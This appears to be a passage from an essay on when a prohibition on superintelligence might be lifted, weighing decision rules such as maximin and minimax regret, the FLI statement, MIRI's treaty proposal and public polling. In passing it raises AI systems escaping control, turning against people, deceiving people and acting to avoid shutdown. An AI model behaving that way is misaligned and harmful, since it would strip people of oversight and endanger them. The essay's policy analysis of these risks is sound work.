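Some people with much stricter limits also hope that AI will help with other dangers. In an online exchange, *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing*, one participant first suggests a risk of about one in 10,000 for each new model, then wonders whether to accept slightly more because AI could help with climate change and eventually nuclear war. He adds that solving these problems might take several more models, and that the risks from those models would start to cancel out the benefit.

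People might reduce these dangers without superintelligence. Better vaccines, early detection of new diseases and controls on the materials for making pathogens would help against engineered pandemics, the largest specific danger besides AI on Ord's list. Arms control could lower the risk of nuclear war. Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could speed up some of this work while the prohibition stayed in place. If such measures cut the existential hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, the acceptable risk from superintelligence would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the best wait in the earlier example would grow from 30 years to 53.

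This reply to Aaronson is strong on pandemics, because governments already know many of the measures that would help and mostly need to pay for them. It is weaker on war, where the obstacle is rivalry between states and better tools may not help. Narrow AI can also help people who want to make a pathogen. But even a partial reduction in these dangers makes waiting safer, and so weakens the case for accepting a given risk from superintelligence.

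### The speed of safety research

When the hazard, m, is small compared with the speed of safety research, k, the highest acceptable risk is roughly m divided by k. It therefore doubles if the hazard doubles and halves if safety research goes twice as fast.

Published estimates suggest a range for m, but almost nothing comparable exists for k. To measure k, researchers would have to estimate the risk from superintelligence at two dates by the same reliable method. No such method exists, so the rates in Bostrom's tables are assumptions.

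Past progress also would not show how fast safety research would go under a prohibition. Researchers would have more time, and perhaps more public money, but they could not experiment on the system they were trying to make safe. Companies might also lose interest in a product they were not allowed to build. Suppose the starting risk is 20%, the hazard is 0.1% a year, and the ban slows safety progress from 10% a year to 1%. The best launch date would then move from 30 years away to 79, the risk at launch would rise from 1% to 9%, and humanity's overall chance of survival would fall from 96% to 84%. Waiting would still be better than launching at once, but most of the benefit would be gone.

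*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes roughly linear progress, so the risk falls by about the same number of percentage points each year rather than by a constant percentage. If it fell by one point a year, that reduction would be about ten times the risk added by a yearly hazard of 0.1%, and the best policy would be to wait until no risk remained. But getting from 2% to 1% may well be much harder than getting from 50% to 49%. If research stalled for good when the chance of extinction was 5%, further waiting would gain nothing, and by the same reasoning humanity should launch despite that risk.

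## Choosing without reliable probabilities

The timing models depend on figures that nobody can estimate reliably. Some philosophers conclude that the choice should not rest on a probability. If the worst outcome is irreversible and nobody knows how likely it is, they would compare the possible outcomes and choose the option that limits the damage.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, traces the problem to 1921, when the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each argued that people sometimes cannot put a probability on an event. A roulette wheel has known odds, but Keynes wrote of the prospect of a European war, "We simply do not know". Deep uncertainty means that no probability can be defended well enough to base a decision on it. An expert can still produce a number if pressed. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher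 Jon Elster, a political scientist is asked how likely Norway is to be a democracy in the year 3000, and nobody would act on the answer.

Sunstein suspects that no one has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood is hard or impossible to quantify because nothing like them has happened before.

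One old method is to treat every possibility as equally likely. If superintelligence is either safe or unsafe, the risk is 50%. But if someone divides "unsafe" into an AI that kills everyone and an AI that only seizes control, there are three possibilities and the risk becomes 67%, although nothing about the AI has changed. Sunstein calls the method essentially arbitrary.

A range of probabilities is often more useful than a single estimate. Someone who shared Aaronson's 2% limit and believed the risk was between 5% and 50% would keep the prohibition without needing a better estimate. But if the range includes the limit, it doesn't settle whether to permit superintelligence. This will happen often, because proposed limits and risk estimates both vary so widely.

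### The least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. As Sunstein recounts, Rawls thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and they could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives.

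In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to build a precautionary principle for environmental policy, and added the condition that the threat must be realistic. He imagines a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who knew nothing about the odds would sensibly pick the second.

Sunstein is more sceptical of the maximin rule. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though he accepts it in certain conditions. In his later essay, he finds it most sensible when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and caution does not mean giving up a great deal.

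Of the conditions for using maximin, the lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest to accept for superintelligence. Even so, Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually put some bounds on the probabilities. Maximin ignores those bounds, so it leads to the same decision whether the risk is between 1% and 5% or between 50% and 90%.

Extinction is an intolerable worst case, but the argument also needs a minimum that is acceptable and guaranteed. Life under a prohibition would be acceptable to most healthy people in rich countries, but not to someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence might cure. It also couldn't be guaranteed, because a war or a pandemic could strike during the prohibition.

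The condition that people care little about further gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If the only gain were wealth, the condition might nearly hold, because in Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption makes life only a sixth better. The condition fails if the gains include the much longer lives Bostrom considers, at least for people who want them.

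The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two ways to defend caution when the gains are large. The economist Jonathan Aldred argues that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Taken strictly, this would forbid any risk of extinction, even the minute one that Häggström runs by crossing a street. The philosopher Stephen John argues instead that a government's duty not to harm people overrides its duty to do them good. On that view, deaths caused by an AI that the government permitted would count for more than deaths from diseases that the AI might have cured. This is more plausible, but a government that bans superintelligence stops other people from developing the cure, which is more than failing to help the sick.

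A temporary prohibition comes much closer to meeting the condition, because most people would still get the benefits later, and only those who died in the meantime would lose them.

### A flight to Chicago

John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is irrational even in everyday life. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which he can take only if he flies there the next day. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, he must stay in New York however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. The rule would also stop him from crossing a bridge or getting married, since either could end in disaster.

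A defender of Rawls can reply that the example does not meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin, because the traveller knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi's answer was that maximin gives reasonable results only where weighing outcomes by their probability would give nearly the same ones, and that where the two methods differ substantially, maximin is wrong.

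His underlying complaint is that it makes no sense to base a decision entirely on a very unlikely disaster. This problem is especially serious for a rule about when to lift a prohibition, because maximin may justify imposing a ban but provides no way to end it. If safety research reduced the risk of extinction from 50% to one in a billion, the worst possible result of a launch would still be extinction, so under maximin the ban would stay.

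Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic might solve this, since the government could lift the ban once catastrophe was no longer a credible prospect. But someone would have to decide when that was, and Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already assigns it a low probability. A credibility test would therefore still involve a risk threshold, though not a numerical one. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, add that it is unclear how much evidence of a threat to require. If the slightest sign of harm is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat, but if regulators demand a lot of evidence first, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was designed for.

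### A catastrophic story for every option

The precautionary principle is the idea that a lack of scientific proof should not stop people from preventing serious harm. Its versions vary widely in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, drawn up by scientists, lawyers and activists at a meeting in the United States, called for precautions even where cause and effect are not fully established, and put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Häggström and Russell would both put that burden on AI developers.

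The philosopher Neil Manson criticized an extreme version of the precautionary principle, which he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to justify stopping it. Turner and Hartzell explain that his objection parallels a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God as a precaution against eternal punishment, but for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Likewise, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence might provoke a nuclear war over suspected cheating, or leave people helpless against an asteroid that only a superintelligence could have deflected. Sunstein concludes in *Paralyzing Principle* that because every option carries risks, trying to guard against all of them would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

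The usual reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This answers the asteroid objection, because large impacts are very rare, but not the objections from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which are credible dangers. A supporter of the ban would have to argue that superintelligence is more likely to destroy humanity than these are, which is a claim about probability even if it doesn't require exact figures.

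Past precautions offer limited guidance. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined cases that critics regard as excessive precaution and found that regulators had often imposed no rule at all, and that most of the rules they did impose were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Ignoring early warnings had often led to serious and lasting harm. This supports early action against ordinary hazards, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be far more burdensome than a warning label. Sunstein notes that defenders of maximin once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he thinks both examples now look badly outdated.

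### Counting the cost of a wrong choice

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule, called minimax regret. An option's regret in a given state of the world is the difference between the best result achievable in that state and the result the option would deliver. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across all possible states is smallest.

Suppose first that the prohibition would be permanent. Lifting it has an overall value of 100 if superintelligence is safe and 0 if it is not. Keeping it has a value of 10 either way. These numbers are invented.

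| | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the ban | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep it permanently | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

A government that keeps the ban misses out on 90 if the AI is safe, while one that lifts it loses the 10 that people would have had under the ban if the AI is unsafe. Minimax regret therefore favours lifting the ban, whereas maximin favours keeping it.

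Now suppose that waiting only delays the system while researchers find out whether it is safe. If it is safe, people get nearly all the benefit, worth 95. If it isn't, they avoid the catastrophe and have some chance of building a safe system later, which together are worth 60.

| | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the ban now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
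| Wait, then decide | 95 | 60 | 60 | 5 |

Both rules now favour waiting. The launch is as good and as dangerous as before, but the alternative is better, so a government that launches an unsafe system gives up 60 instead of 10. The result depends on whether the government can later reverse a decision to wait. Someone who defends an early launch by comparing it only with a permanent ban leaves out the option that does best under both rules.

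Minimax regret also depends on how much better life would be with superintelligence. If a ban would be permanent, the rule favours lifting it only if a successful launch is worth more than twice as much as a world without superintelligence. This condition is easily met in Bostrom's simple model, where people live 1,400 years after a successful launch and 40 without superintelligence. It is not met in Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, even with infinite wealth.

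The loss of 5 in the table corresponds to a delay of about two years, if 2.5% of people die each year and only those alive today count. A longer delay would make both results of waiting worse. If it lasted more than roughly 20 years, minimax regret would favour lifting the ban at once, while maximin would still favour waiting.

The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret to maximin as a form of precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that precaution means avoiding the worst case. He adds that minimax regret requires numerical values for the outcomes, while maximin only requires ranking them.

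When a choice has only two options and two possible states, as in these tables, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely. A government that used it to avoid guessing the risk would in effect be assuming a 50% risk. With the payoffs above, the break-even risk is 90% if the ban is permanent and about 8% if it is a delay, so anyone who thought the risk was 3% would want to lift the ban now in either case.

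### When another catastrophe strikes first

Neither table includes the risk of other catastrophes during the wait. Suppose that a pandemic or a war might wipe out humanity before the government lifts the ban, and that a safe superintelligence launched today would prevent it.

| | AI is safe, no other catastrophe | AI is unsafe | AI is safe, another catastrophe strikes during the wait | Worst result | Largest regret |
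|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the ban now | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait, then decide | 95 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin no longer favours either option, because both can end in extinction. Minimax regret now favours lifting the ban, since the largest regret comes from having waited while something else killed everyone. If the catastrophe left survivors and a world worth more than 40, both rules would again favour waiting.

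The reversal is troubling because the new column appears in the table whether the catastrophe is likely or almost impossible. If the hazard were 0.1% a year, a two-year wait would carry a 0.2% risk. Weighting the catastrophe by that probability raises the break-even risk from AI only from 7.7% to 8.0%, but under minimax regret the same 0.2% risk reverses the decision. Manson's objection therefore applies to this rule too, and anyone who wants a particular verdict can try to get it by adding a suitable disaster to the table.

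Leaving the disaster out would be no better, since wars and pandemics do happen. A decision-maker has to judge which dangers are serious enough to include, and that requires at least a rough idea of how likely they are.

### The value of keeping the choice open

One argument for delay does not require unusual pessimism. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people are uncertain about the results of a decision, may learn more later, and have at least one option they could not reverse, the reversible options deserve extra credit, now usually called option value. A government that leaves a rainforest standing can still log it next year, but it cannot restore the forest after logging it.

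In the delay table, lifting the ban now is worth 50 on average if the AI has an even chance of being safe. Waiting for researchers to find out whether it is safe raises the average to 77.5. If they learned nothing, the government would face the same odds later for a slightly smaller benefit, and the average would be 47.5. Delay is therefore worse than an immediate launch unless people learn something from it or make the system safer.

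A prohibition that held back safety research would therefore lose much of this benefit.

American regulatory guidance in force until 2023 told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has drawbacks too. Sunstein adds that an agency without enough information to decide usually can't quantify those drawbacks either. In ordinary regulation, "wait and learn" often means leaving a product on the market while scientists study it. Under a prohibition, it would mean keeping superintelligence off the market, so the people hoping to benefit would bear the consequences of ignorance.

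Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), an economic model of technologies that raise productivity but may turn out to be harmful. When society can learn about the danger over time, the best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, so larger benefits don't always justify more haste. But the case for gradual adoption depends on people being able to use a technology in a few places and contain what goes wrong, and a superintelligence that escaped control in one place might not stay there.

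### Never staking everything

Gamblers can avoid ruin by following the Kelly criterion, a formula that sets how much to stake for the best long-run growth. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet, and a win returns twice his stake. If he stakes all his money ten times in a row, he ends up on average with about six times what he started with, but he has a 99.4% chance of ending up with nothing. If he stakes a fifth of his money each time, as the formula recommends, his money typically grows by about 2% a bet and he always has something left.

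People sometimes apply this to AI. Most new technologies risk only part of what humanity has, so people can lose a bet and carry on. Launching an AI that might kill everyone risks all of it, and a species that keeps accepting such bets will eventually lose one, however good the odds.

This argument is strong against a policy of repeated risks. Häggström warns that someone who accepted a 2% risk for one new model would presumably accept it for the next, and for every competitor's models too. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

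The Kelly criterion provides a much weaker argument against a single launch. It works because the gambler will play many more rounds, and his long-run growth rate is irrelevant to a bet that nobody will repeat. Any calculation that includes the future already counts the value of the opportunities humanity would lose through extinction. That value is a reason to demand better odds, but it doesn't rule out the bet. Applied literally, the criterion treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so it would forbid even a 10^-30 chance of extinction.

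Bostrom's objection to the Russian roulette comparison applies here too, because people who decline the bet still face other dangers. For superintelligence, the sensible part of the gambler's rule is to split the bet where possible, for example by using weaker systems first and stopping if they go wrong.

### Deciding by the highest credible estimate

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. People may be unable to assign precise probabilities and so assume the odds are against them, or they may think bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the odds are known. Only the first gives a reason to relax caution as knowledge improves, and a temporary prohibition needs such a reason.

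A less extreme rule, known as Γ-maximin, builds on that idea. The decision-maker calculates the average result of each option under every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out, then chooses the option whose lowest average is highest. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025), a critique of precautionary reasoning, lists this rule alongside maximin and minimax regret.

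Under this rule, with the payoffs in the delay table, the government would lift the ban once the highest credible estimate of the risk fell below 7.7%. It would keep the ban if credible estimates ran from 1% to 40%. If research narrowed them to between 0.1% and 3%, it would lift the ban even though extinction was still possible, whereas maximin would not allow the ban to end.

The 7.7% limit is no more reliable than the payoffs used to calculate it. If the loss from a delay were 0.05 instead of 5, as it might be for someone who gave great weight to future generations, the limit would fall to about 0.08%. The government would also have to be equally pessimistic about war and pandemics, and it might lift the ban sooner if it knew little about those dangers. Because the rule uses only the highest credible estimate, one pessimist could keep the ban in force indefinitely unless someone had the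 authority to decide whose estimates count.

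## Scientific consensus and public support instead of a number

A rule that relies on the highest credible estimate needs somebody to decide whose estimates are credible. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter published in October 2025, would leave this to scientists collectively and require the public to agree as well. The statement is a single sentence and does not mention a probability. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

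The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, wrote and circulated the letter. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, the Center for AI Safety put the number above 50,000 by November, and the letter's website has since shown 71,390. FLI's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, shows a mixed group of signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and an adviser to the Pope.

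FLI didn't explain in its press release why the letter has no number, but fewer people would probably have signed if it had one. FLI wrote the letter to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Russell, who signed, sets his limit at one in 100 million per year. He described the letter as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says he signed because the risk should be very low, though "not zero", before anyone builds superintelligence. Bengio asks for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be beyond human control, in which case no consensus that it is safe could be sound. These people agree that nobody should build superintelligence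 now, but they would probably disagree about when to start.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, has defended the letter's lack of detail by arguing that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of an open letter. But to enforce such a ban, lawmakers had to write an age into the law, and whoever lifts a prohibition on superintelligence will need an equally definite criterion.

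Tegmark may not object to numbers at that stage. In November 2025, he debated the letter with Dean Ball, a former White House official, on a programme hosted by Liron Shapira. According to an unofficial summary, *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?*, he wants developers to quantify the safety of their systems, as drug companies do through clinical trials. If the summary is accurate, someone would have to decide which figures were good enough.

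### What scientists would have to agree on

"Safely" cannot mean without any risk, because no system could meet that standard. Anyone who says that superintelligence will be safe therefore has some acceptable level of risk in mind, whether or not they state it.

Suppose a hundred scientists all put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. Those who would accept up to 1% would call the project safe, and those who would accept only 0.1% would not. A vote would show a divided field even though they all agreed on the risk. A vote could also hide disagreement. A scientist who estimates the risk at 1% and would accept 2% could join a consensus with one who estimates it at 0.01% and would accept 0.1%, and the public would not learn that their estimates differed by a factor of 100.

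Similarly, two groups of physicists called the Brookhaven collider safe, although the limits on risk they found reassuring differed by a factor of 5,000.

The letter also requires a prediction from scientists, since the consensus must be that superintelligence *will be* done safely. AI researchers can judge whether a method of controlling superintelligence works, but they have no special authority on whether the company that builds it will apply the method properly with a rival close behind, because that depends on people and institutions.

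It is equally unclear which scientists should count. Staff at AI companies know the systems best, but they have the most to gain from a launch. Many AI researchers elsewhere have never studied safety, and many safety researchers took up the subject because they were already worried. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% would have fallen short of a two-thirds majority even if all of them had considered the risk acceptable.

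A small group could decide the result under many voting rules. If "broad" consensus meant agreement by 90% of a panel of twenty, three pessimists could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If it meant a simple majority, eleven optimists could end the ban against the votes of the other nine. Whoever appointed the panel could therefore decide the outcome in advance, especially if the members' views were already public. A larger panel would make each member less important, but whoever appointed it could still choose members for their views. Its members would also all be wrong if they relied on the same few safety tests and those tests were misleading.

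One advantage of consensus over a number is that it can reflect good reasons for thinking something safe that scientists cannot turn into a probability. The Brookhaven physicists believed they had such reasons. If researchers understood a superintelligence well enough to explain why it could not turn against people, and critics had tried hard to find a flaw and failed, that might be better evidence of safety than a calculated risk of one in a million. The strength of that evidence would still depend on how hard the critics had tried and whether they could examine the system itself.

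### How MIRI's researchers would end a halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, which some existing models already exceed, and restrict research into better AI methods.

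They leave the terms for ending the halt open to debate, but suggest several. Alignment researchers, who study how to give AI the goals its developers intend, should have a record of solving problems over years. There should also be an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop the technology carefully. World leaders could add conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

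This divides the work more sensibly than the letter does. Scientists would judge the methods, and separate conditions would cover who builds the system and how closely others can watch them. But the researchers do not list public support as a condition, and their treaty would give control to a council that starts with two members, the United States and China.

They don't name an acceptable risk either. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That rules out 10%, but it doesn't tell us whether to lift the halt at 1% or 0.01%. They also think leaders might one day have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Leaders could hardly do that without at least rough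 probabilities.

The demand for a track record has a deeper problem, which is that researchers could build one only on weaker systems during the halt. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in highly capable systems, where humanity could not recover from a failure. Success on weaker systems would then be weak evidence that the same methods will work at the most dangerous step. Scientists would need some reason to believe that the methods carry over before they could reach a consensus, and it is hard to see how the treaty could guarantee such a reason.

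### Objections to the letter

Ball called the letter counterproductive and silly. He argued that any version precise enough to enforce "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global body with enormous power to stop people everywhere from building superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and said the letter was for stopping AI altogether. Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. But he thinks government in a democracy should mostly react to events rather than try to preempt them.

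The MIRI treaty gives Ball's objection some support, since it would require governments to locate the world's AI chips, inspect data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present race could concentrate power far more, by leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but much weaker if it is decades away.

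Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the letter had demanded a permanent ban. He worries about waiting until superintelligence is "proven safe", because he doesn't understand how the research could continue in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Ball identified a real difficulty, since a temporary ban, unlike a permanent one, needs a test of safety, and the experiments that would provide the evidence may be among those it forbids.

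The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can declare what they value before they know how to achieve it. This defends the letter as a declaration, but it does not make the letter's two conditions easier to apply.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the conditions of scientific consensus and public support. The doubt seems exaggerated for scientific consensus, since regulators routinely approve new medicines on expert advice. It is a better objection to requiring public support, because people have often come to accept a technology by using it or watching others use it, and nobody could try superintelligence while it was prohibited.

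### What Americans told the pollsters

FLI released a poll with the letter and reported that 64% of Americans agreed with waiting and 5% supported the status quo. The figures come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" describes systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks.

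The 64% combines two different answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 34% of Americans said developers should build superhuman AI only after somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe, while 30% said developers should never build it. The first answer is the closest to the letter.

This makes the second condition harder to meet than the headline suggests. If the 30% meant what they said, even a perfect demonstration of safety would not persuade them, so support could reach at most 70%, and only if everyone else agreed, including the undecided. FLI has not said whether 70% would count as strong public support.

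The 5% is also a narrow measure of support for the status quo, because it counts only those who want AI developed "as quickly as possible". Another 11% or so preferred development through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to what happens now. Tegmark includes these people, and everyone who was unsure, when he claims that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Still, the 5% and the 11% together make up only a small minority, about 16%.

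Some respondents supported incompatible policies. Among people who work in AI, 52% backed unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach with them, so at least a few must have supported both. Nationally, 73% supported slow and heavily regulated development. Polls like this measure unease well, but they are much less useful for learning which rule people would choose.

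Of the respondents who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or banned, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. This seems to show that opposition does not come from ignorance, but the test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects a belief that AI behaves dangerously.

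The public might be willing to let scientists judge the first condition, scientific consensus. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about half of respondents wanted international or independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. But 30% of those most worried about AI's long-term effects trusted nobody for guidance on its safety, compared with about 20% of all respondents. A scientific consensus would therefore have the least influence on many of the people whose support is missing.

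Opinion can also change quickly. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% two years earlier. The wording of a question probably matters about as much. The Lowy Institute reported only two answers, while the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% thought the risks were greater. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in the same month as FLI's poll and found mixed views about AI in general. A law that required public support would therefore have to specify the question, the share of people who must agree and perhaps for how long. It would also have to specify which countries' publics count, since a launch would endanger people in every country.

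### Aviation safety and the 4,000-fold gap

Researchers at the University of Queensland came closer to asking the public for a number. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94% of the 933 Australians they surveyed expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than aviation's. The full results are in a technical report dated November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

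Noetel does not show how he arrived at 4,000, but he seems to have multiplied the probability of a catastrophe by a toll of between two and three billion people and spread the result over the rest of the century. He puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year. Four thousand times that is 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, which matches his picture of five Dreamliners crashing every day. Over the 75 years to 2100, it comes to 45 million deaths. He also cites forecasters with good records who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. A 2% chance of about 2.25 billion deaths gives the same average of 45 million. His higher figure, that AI experts consider the risk 30,000 times greater than in aviation, fits a 12% chance of about 2.8 billion deaths.

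The two figures are not directly comparable because the aviation figure is based on actual deaths, whereas the AI figure is an average over forecasts. In most of the futures the forecasters imagine, no AI catastrophe happens. The result also depends heavily on the assumed death toll. With the same 2% chance of catastrophe, AI would be about 1,400 times as dangerous as flying if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, and about 14,000 times as dangerous if it killed everyone.

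Noetel states the aviation standard as a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight, but the multiple of 4,000 appears to compare total deaths per year. If people used AI a trillion times a year, 600,000 expected deaths would mean a 1 in 1.7 million risk of death per use, only 18 times the risk of a flight. His title is also misleading, because respondents said how safe AI ought to be, not how dangerous they thought it was.

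The broader claim holds despite these problems. Even if the forecasters have overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the expected deaths would still be 40 times those in aviation. It is less certain that respondents had a catastrophe in mind. Many of the 94% may have been thinking of chatbots or self-driving cars. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), only a quarter of Australians surveyed that October thought AI posed a risk of extinction within 20 years.

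Taken literally, their standard would be very strict. If superintelligence were allowed to cause no more expected deaths per year than commercial aviation, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be about 1 in 53 million per year, roughly twice Russell's limit.

The survey's questions about trade-offs give a different impression. Half of the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Bostrom's simple model would allow a 33% risk for the extra 20 years alone, so these respondents are far more cautious than his model would be. But unless many of the rest were undecided, about half would accept a risk of 1% or more, and at least two in five must have both asked for aviation-grade safety and been willing to take a 1% risk for a large enough reward. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because it is reasonable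 to accept more risk for a greater benefit. But a government could get very different limits from the same public by changing the question.

Eighty per cent of respondents would also support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay, although most adults would not live to see it end.

A tenfold reduction in ten years is a fall in risk of about 21% a year, or a k of 0.23 in the timing models. At that rate, Bostrom's rule for people now alive would permit a launch at any risk below about 10%, so it would require no wait. Binder's rule for the species, with a 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, would permit a launch at about 0.4%, after slightly more than ten years. The majority's answer is much closer to Binder's. They may care about humanity's survival as well as their own, or they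 may only have answered without being reminded how many people would die during the wait. Noetel's description of the question doesn't mention any harm from delay.

### What a stated limit adds

The letter's two conditions avoid some difficulties of a numerical limit, but they bring back problems that a limit was supposed to solve. In their case for risk thresholds, Koessler and colleagues say that a common unit lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons can be held to the same standard, so that safety money goes where it prevents the most harm. Scientists who judged each danger separately might, without noticing, demand far stronger evidence about one than about another. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit by estimating the risks without setting a limit, but they add that a limit obliges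 it to act on the estimates.

A number fixed in advance is also harder to loosen unnoticed than a word like "broad". If investors and patients had waited fifteen years for superintelligence, a government might be tempted to decide that 65% of scientists counted as a broad consensus. It could also loosen a numerical limit, but everyone would see the number change.

Numerical limits still have the weaknesses that Koessler and colleagues acknowledge: risk estimates are unreliable, companies have a motive to produce low ones, and choosing the limit requires difficult value judgements. The estimates are unreliable partly because nobody can list all the ways such a general technology might cause harm.

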